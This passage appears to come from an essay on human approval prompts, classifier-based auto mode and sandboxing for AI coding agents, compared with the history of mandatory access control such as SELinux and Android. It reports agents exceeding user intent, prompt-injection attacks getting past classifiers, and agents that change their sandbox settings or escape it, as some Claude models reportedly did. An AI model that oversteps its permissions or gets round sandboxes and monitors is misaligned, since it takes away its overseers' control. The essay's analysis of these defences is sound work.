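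*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, also found that people approve actions without looking closely. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command that reads a secret or deletes data may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than those who didn't. The reason isn't clear from the survey, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about risks is enough.

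Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Participants' decisions depended on the action's risk, whether it fit the task and how well they knew the agent, and they adjusted their scrutiny according to trust and time pressure. People must also notice that an agent has gone wrong before they can interrupt it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that lapses in oversight often happened without the person realizing it.

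### How many harmful actions get through

Suppose the developer answers 100 prompts a day for 250 working days a year, and one requested action in 1,000 is harmful. She then sees 25,000 prompts a year, of which 25 are harmful. If she approves a fraction *a* of the harmful ones, the expected number that get through is

25,000 × 0.001 × *a* = 25*a*.

If she approves harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, then at an overall approval rate of 93% she approves about 23 harmful requests a year, the first after about 11 working days on average. But the overall rate doesn't determine *a*, because all 25 harmful requests could be among the 1,750 prompts she refuses each year. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

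With a sandbox that removes 84% of prompts, she answers 16 a day, or 4,000 a year. The benefit depends on which prompts disappear. The sandbox might make harmful and harmless actions safe in equal proportion, or it might remove only prompts for harmless actions. The table shows the harmful actions that get through each year:

| Share of harmful requests approved | No sandbox | Sandbox also stops 84% of harmful actions | Sandbox removes only harmless prompts |
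|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 24.3 | 3.9 | 24.3 |
| 93% | 23.3 | 3.7 | 23.3 |
| 86% | 21.5 | 3.4 | 21.5 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 2.0 | 12.5 |

In the last column, the sandbox helps only if the developer reads the remaining prompts more carefully. She has more time to do so, because the sandbox cuts her prompts from 100 a day to 16. At half a minute each, they take eight minutes instead of 50. One in 160 of the remaining prompts is harmful, up from one in 1,000. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, so fewer prompts may not be enough.

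Worse, the sandbox may remove the prompt for a harmful action, such as deleting the project's own files, without preventing the action. If 84% of the harmful actions were of this kind, 21 a year would run without a prompt.

### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

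1. The agent may read and search files, and do anything that the user's narrower rules allow.
2. It may edit files inside the project, since the user can review and undo those changes with version control.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web fetches.

The software suspends broad rules such as one allowing every `python` command, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier.

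The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent to argue for a bad action, and keeps the stranger's email away from the classifier. On Monday the agent could open the cloud key without a check, since reading is in the first tier. If it then tried to post the key to the stranger's address, the classifier would find no such request in the developer's messages.

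In Anthropic's auto mode, a quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, across 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's figure that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions comes from this test. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

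In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

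Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers (937 of 1,053). The testers caught six of the 116 that it missed, so adding a human check to every action would have helped very little. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

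The evidence on prompt injection is less informative. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest models, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of the result. Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the classifier harder, and it still missed 7% of them after improvements.

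Auto mode is not a mandatory control, because the user can switch it off and the classifier can be wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Consent or a transfer of blame

On one view, prompts obtain real consent when they are rare and the action clearly matters. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising agents that operate a screen, found that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. Users have also rejected plans in Claude Code and refused unexpected requests on Android, which suggests that people respond to what a prompt contains.

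The other view is that a prompt mainly transfers blame from the software's maker to its user. If the agent pushes sabotaged code after the developer's sixtieth approval of the day, the log will record that she allowed it. An experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, supports this concern. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Policies that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

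The blame argument is convincing for a prompt that appears a hundred times a day, because its designers can predict that users will stop reading it. It is weaker for a single prompt that shows the branch and the changed lines before Monday's push. Even with such a prompt, users' attention is limited. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants avoided more of the manipulative designs when they supervised an agent, but they focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the manipulation around it.

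### Asking less often

Some designs avoid a separate prompt. For example, choosing a file in a file picker also grants access to it. Others try to predict the user's answer. Wijesekera and colleagues showed that software could use the context of a request to predict whether a phone user would want a prompt. Salerno and colleagues describe two recent versions for agents. One uses the context and the user's earlier choices to predict decisions about data access. The other, Hedwig, learns from developers' feedback when a coding agent should ask.

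Past approvals are poor training data if people gave them without reading the prompts. A program that always predicted "approve" would match Claude Code users 97% of the time and never block an action. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to delete a folder with one command might try another command.

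Prudentia, the label-based agent from Kolluri and colleagues, asks for approval only when an action conflicts with the policy on its labels. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents comment and vote on simulated websites, an ordinary agent needed between one and four approvals per task on average. Prudentia needed none, and no attack succeeded. These tasks suit Prudentia because it never has to read text written by strangers to complete them.

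Fixed rules decide when to ask for approval, so a hijacked model can't suppress the prompt. An attacker might still influence what the prompt displays, so Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and where the data came from. They chose not to offer an equivalent of endorsement for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate often depends heavily on the situation.

If an agent misread the developer's own request and tried to delete the wrong folder, Prudentia wouldn't prompt her for approval, since no labels would conflict. To catch that mistake, she needs a prompt for deletions, whatever the labels are.

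## Why some mandatory controls lasted and others were switched off

A developer who tires of approval prompts can click through them, and one whose builds keep breaking in a strict sandbox can turn it off. People have similarly had to decide whether to put up with mandatory access control since the 1980s. Few customers bought the first commercial systems that had it, and many Linux users disabled a later version, but most people with a phone now use it without knowing.

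### The Orange Book

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of commercial operating systems. Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the department had previously paid contractors to build secure systems and now hoped ordinary vendors would do it. The ratings ran from D (minimal protection) to A1 (a formally verified design). Classes C1 and C2 required only discretionary controls. From B1 upward, a system had to label its data and stop untrusted programs from copying secrets to places where people with lower clearances could read them.

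The National Computer Security Center, which ran the evaluations, expected vendors to pass C2 with their existing products, add labels to reach B1, and then build stronger systems as demand grew. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". But the demand for stronger systems never came. Lipner's figures show 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat evaluations. Of these, 33 were in the C classes, 28 at B1 and only 15 higher. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to market it. Digital Equipment called off the evaluation of its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small.

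The controls also interfered with ordinary work. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a military email system based on the Bell–LaPadula model and found it almost unusable. Such systems needed "trusted processes" that could break the rules, and these exceptions undermined the model's guarantees. Vendors also couldn't predict what the evaluators would require. An early draft of the criteria listed IBM's RACF security product as a candidate for C2, but RACF received only C1. According to Lipner, people at the time thought this was because RACF didn't ensure that new files were free of old data.

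The center eventually accepted a weaker standard. A 1987 policy, promoted as "C2 by '92", told agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, which didn't have to include mandatory controls. Vendors complied by putting their standard products through the evaluation. The government's buying power was enough to establish a minimum, but not to create a market for stricter systems.

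Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication, calls mandatory security a blind alley. That description fits the secrecy labels the book required, but it is too broad for mandatory control in general, since new versions of Android were enforcing SELinux's mandatory controls on every process by 2015.

### Fedora's retreat

Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, first tried SELinux in 2004 with a strict policy from the National Security Agency that covered the whole system. *What is SELinux targeted policy?* (Walsh, 2004), a message from a Red Hat engineer, reports that the company found hundreds of problems. Users who had customized their machines in unexpected ways kept running into conflicts with the policy. To turn SELinux off, they only had to edit a settings file or add `selinux=0` to the boot options. A high percentage of Fedora's own developers seemed to have done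 so during testing, according to *please try SELinux again* (Walters, 2004). Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* explains that in the finished release, Fedora Core 2, SELinux was available only to people who asked for it during installation.

Fedora Core 3 turned SELinux on by default, but with a "targeted" policy that confined only nine system services, such as the web server and the name server. Almost everything else ran in a domain called `unconfined_t`, where ordinary Unix permissions mostly controlled access. If the policy interfered with the web server, an administrator could lift the restrictions on that server alone. Red Hat supported only the targeted policy in the corresponding version of its commercial system.

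Writing rules for even nine services took considerable work. *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3* (Edge, 2004) examined the rules for `ntpd`, which keeps a computer's clock accurate. The rules listed its files, its network port, the kinds of socket it could create and its access to a source of random numbers. The detail needed for this one service helps explain why a policy for every program had failed.

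Some people on Fedora's mailing lists disliked the narrower approach. In *Core 2 SELinux installation*, one participant compares confining a mail server but not the Mozilla browser to double-locking the front door and leaving the bathroom window open. Another replies that a relaxed policy would be easier to get right, so fewer people would disable SELinux entirely. The strict policy's default settings had already undone much of its protection against the browser.

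The second argument held up well for system services. Fedora Core 4 confined dozens more programs, according to the Fedora Project's *Confined Domains*. By Core 5, the strict and targeted policies treated system programs almost identically, according to a Fedora developer in *No more selinux-policy-*-sources*. But only the strict policy tried to restrict programs that users ran themselves, such as Firefox. An AI agent on a developer's laptop is also a program the user runs, so a targeted policy like this would leave it in `unconfined_t`.

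### How many people turn SELinux off

Fedora's voluntary hardware survey gives a rough idea of how many machines had SELinux enabled. In February 2008 it showed 46.7% of 347,347 registered machines. Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, noted that many of those machines ran older releases that had never reported the setting. Among Fedora 8 machines, which had reported it from the start, Morris put the figure at 94%. The machines counted as enabled included some that only logged violations instead of enforcing the policy. In July 2010, Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, quoted 68.9% from the same survey, while noting gaps in the data.

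Sundaram was replying to a developer who said that nobody he knew enabled SELinux and guessed that experienced users turned it off because of past trouble. If so, developers were the least likely to notice when SELinux broke their software.

Some server software still asks for SELinux to be off or only logging:

- Chef requires permissive mode for its Chef 360 platform.
- Cloudera's *SELinux* recommends disabling it on every machine in a cluster until the cluster is running.
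- An older Kubernetes installation guide told users to switch to permissive mode. Georgiev, in *install-kubeadm*, made the change permanent, because SELinux could otherwise return after a restart and break the cluster.
- Sidero Labs' documentation for Talos Linux, a newer system, gives permissive mode as the default because some network and storage add-ons don't yet work with SELinux.

These examples don't show how common the practice is, but it creates a problem for agents. Suppose the developer gives her agent administrator rights on a test server and asks it to install one of these products. The vendor's instructions will include a command that removes the mandatory control, and running it would be a reasonable way to do what she asked.

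Administrators who leave SELinux on may weaken it in other ways. In *From Paranoia to Compliance*, Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2025) studied 316 online questions about securing systems and found that access control was among the hardest subjects. They cite an earlier study of 486 posts in which administrators often granted too much access while trying to fix an access denial. A ready-made policy doesn't always prevent this. SELinux's standard policy assumes an environment that doesn't match the one an administrator manages, according to *TOMOYO Linux* (2026), which describes another mandatory access control system for Linux.

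Red Hat has had trouble with its own policy too. *The SELinux problem that cast months-long shadow* (Horky, 2025) describes a failure in a program that collects data from customers' servers. In February 2024 an update moved some of the program's working files to a temporary directory, where SELinux blocked the signature-checking tool GnuPG from writing. The program crashed and its service wasn't set to restart, so affected servers stopped reporting and could no longer update themselves. Red Hat's *insights-client bug fix and enhancement update* (2023) had already put the program's own domain in permissive mode, but GnuPG ran in a different domain.

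Neither the manual nor the automated tests had checked for SELinux denials. Horky, who wrote the faulty update, recommends checking for them automatically rather than turning SELinux off.

### Android's gradual enforcement

Stephen Smalley, who had helped create SELinux, took the opposite approach on phones. *Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (Smalley and Craig, 2013) describes a small policy, written from scratch and designed so that users and app developers wouldn't notice it. It confined Android's privileged system programs and separated apps from one another, and app developers didn't have to write any rules. The policy had 1,251 `allow` rules, compared with 96,010 in Fedora's.

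Smalley and Craig then tested the policy against published attacks that they hadn't read about when they wrote it. One, GingerBreak, took over the system program that managed storage cards. The policy stopped GingerBreak at its first step, when it tried to look up information about that program. An attacker could have learned the same information in advance, so Smalley and Craig allowed that step. The policy then blocked a later step as well.

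Google introduced enforcement over three releases. According to the Android Open Source Project, Android 4.3 only logged violations, Android 4.4 enforced the policy on four important system programs, and Android 5.0 enforced it on all of the more than 60 domains that existed by then. Developers could also leave a single new domain in permissive mode while the rest of the phone stayed protected, which gave them time to find broken features before customers did.

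Phone owners had little reason to turn the policy off, but manufacturers could loosen it through the rules they add to support their own hardware and features. For *SEPAL* (2021), Yu, Yang and colleagues collected 595,236 such rules from 774 system images by 72 manufacturers. They trained a classifier on Google's official policy, and it flagged 7,111 distinct added rules that looked risky or unnecessary. The share of flagged permissions rose from around 8% in Android 7 to nearly 18% in Android 9.

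Some of these rules undid specific protections. On phones with certain MediaTek chips, the official policy let only one system program reach a flawed storage driver, but manufacturers' extra rules opened another route to it. A rule flagged by the classifier isn't necessarily dangerous, though four of the seven manufacturers that Yu and colleagues contacted confirmed their findings. Android's mandatory control has survived, but on some phones it protects less than Google intended.

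### iOS, Chrome and the Mac App Store

Apple built its sandboxes on a FreeBSD framework that lets companies add access rules to the kernel as separate modules. Watson, who led the framework's development, describes it in *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (2013). The App Store and the sandbox for third-party apps both came to the iPhone in July 2008. Many desktop programs assumed they could open any file the user could, but Apple never let iPhone apps depend on this. Apple also controlled the store, and the phone stopped any app whose digital signature became invalid while it was running.

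Chrome had a narrower target, its renderer processes, and website owners don't have to write a policy. Watson reproduces part of Chrome's Mac profile, which starts by denying everything and then makes exceptions. Comments beside some of the exceptions cite numbered bug reports, and one exception exists because controls on fully zoomed pages needed it. Google could fix such a problem once for every user.

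The Mac was harder to sandbox because it already had decades of software. Apple began in 2007 with risky system components, such as video decoders. From July 2012, it also required a sandbox for apps sold through the Mac App Store. Developers who couldn't comply could still sell their apps elsewhere. In 2014 Panic took its web-development editor Coda out of the store because some features didn't work in the sandbox. Bare Bones Software's text editor BBEdit left the same year and returned in 2019. Both editors are used to work on many files in many places, so they resemble coding agents more closely than phone games do.

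Chrome, by contrast, used Apple's sandbox without being in the store. Developers therefore had reasons besides the store's rule to adopt a sandbox, and the rule couldn't force them to sandbox the most demanding programs.

### Which explanations fit

Watson gives technical and commercial reasons for the change since the Orange Book. Vendors of earlier secure systems had modified the kernel directly, so each new version of the operating system could conflict with their changes. A framework made those changes easier to maintain, and faster computers made the extra checks more tolerable. FreeBSD's framework still took from 2003 to 2009 to become part of the standard kernel, partly because early versions slowed the system even for people who weren't using the framework.

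The commercial reason was that the threat had changed. Phone makers needed to protect one user from untrustworthy apps, whereas the Orange Book was designed to protect users from each other. Watson's examples are companies that adopted the framework, so they can't show how many others rejected it. The table compares five further explanations across the cases, with coding agents in the last row.

| Case | Policy came ready-made | No old software to break | Distributor could refuse programs | Narrow targets first | Normal work rarely blocked | Outcome |
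|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, B1 and above | Partly | No | No | No | No | Few buyers |
| Fedora, strict | Yes | No | No | No | No | Retreat |
| Fedora, targeted | Yes | No | No | Yes | Mostly | Lasted |
| Android | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lasted, with looser rules |
| iOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Lasted |
| Chrome | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Mac App Store | Partly | No | In the store only | Partly | Not for some tools | Mixed |
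| Coding agents | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Undecided |

A ready-made policy isn't enough to make a control last, because Fedora's strict policy was ready-made too. Starting on a new platform helps explain why the controls lasted on iOS but not why they lasted on Android, which already had a large app market when SELinux arrived. Android also didn't depend on strict vetting of apps. Smalley and Craig noted that Google's store had no formal review for new apps at the time, but the kernel confined every app regardless of where it came from.

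In every case, the best explanation for whether a control lasted is how rarely it blocked normal work. This is partly circular, since people have little reason to remove a control they never notice. The other conditions matter mainly because they help prevent such disruption. Google and Red Hat prevented it by starting with a few system programs, and Apple did so on the iPhone by setting the rules before anyone had written apps for its store.

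It also matters who can turn the control off. On Fedora, the person whose program failed was often the administrator, who could disable SELinux in a minute. An iPhone user whose app fails can only complain to its developer, who then has to fix the app. But these are a few well-known cases, and several conditions occur together in them, so they can't show how much each one contributed.

### How agents compare

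Coding agents have some of the advantages that phones and browsers had. A few companies make the most popular ones and can ship a default policy to all their users. If Codex's sandbox breaks a common build tool, OpenAI can fix the profile once, as Google did with Chrome. The products are also new enough that their makers can still change the defaults, as Anthropic did with auto mode.

Shared runtimes also help mandatory controls last. On Android, a single system process starts every app, and Smalley and Craig modified it to give each app its security label. A runtime that starts every tool for an agent could label the tools in the same way, so tool developers wouldn't each have to write a policy. This would work only if the tools run as separate processes.

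Agents are hard to confine mainly because their tasks vary. Chrome's renderer needs roughly the same services for every page, so Google can find most of the missing permissions in testing. The permissions a general-purpose agent needs change with each request, so testing can't find them all.

Coding agents also use tools that long predate them, such as `git`, package managers and cloud command-line tools, many of which expect to find settings and credentials in the user's home folder. Vendors therefore can't start afresh as Apple did in 2008. Their position is more like that of Coda's developers, except that an agent can run almost any program on the computer, including ones it has just written.

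Vendors also have a commercial reason to loosen the rules. Customers notice immediately when an agent can't finish a job, but they notice the value of a sandbox only when something goes wrong. In the Terminal-Bench tests described earlier, Claude Code with its permission checks off solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 41.7% for the more confined L3M agents with a shell. L3M wasn't fully tuned, so confinement may not account for the whole gap, but a buyer comparing scores would still prefer Claude Code. Users started a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions with permission checks off, which shows the same preference.

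Large customers can counter the tendency to switch controls off by requiring a sandbox on every employee's machine, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's administrator settings already support. The Orange Book suggests that such requirements could set a minimum, although vendors may do no more than meet it.

Unlike an ordinary program, an agent can also respond to a denial by reading the error message and looking for another way to finish. When SELinux blocked GnuPG, Red Hat's program crashed. An agent might save the file in a permitted folder instead, but it might also change the sandbox's settings or escape from it, as some Claude models did. If the developer never sees the denial, she may not see the workaround either. Vendors can hide routine refusals from users, but somebody should still review the logs.

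The developer could start by following the example of Fedora's targeted policy and Android's staged rollout. On her laptop, she could first enforce a few rules that almost no task should need to break, such as keeping the agent away from her cloud key and its own sandbox settings. She could log other unusual accesses for a few weeks and then restrict one tool at a time. Microsoft Execution Containers and the Codex sandbox can already express such rules for the commands they confine.

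If she started with a narrow policy, the agent could still read the stranger's email and change the project, much as Fedora left the browser unconfined. But a policy strict enough to prevent that would also stop Monday's repair, and she would probably turn it off.
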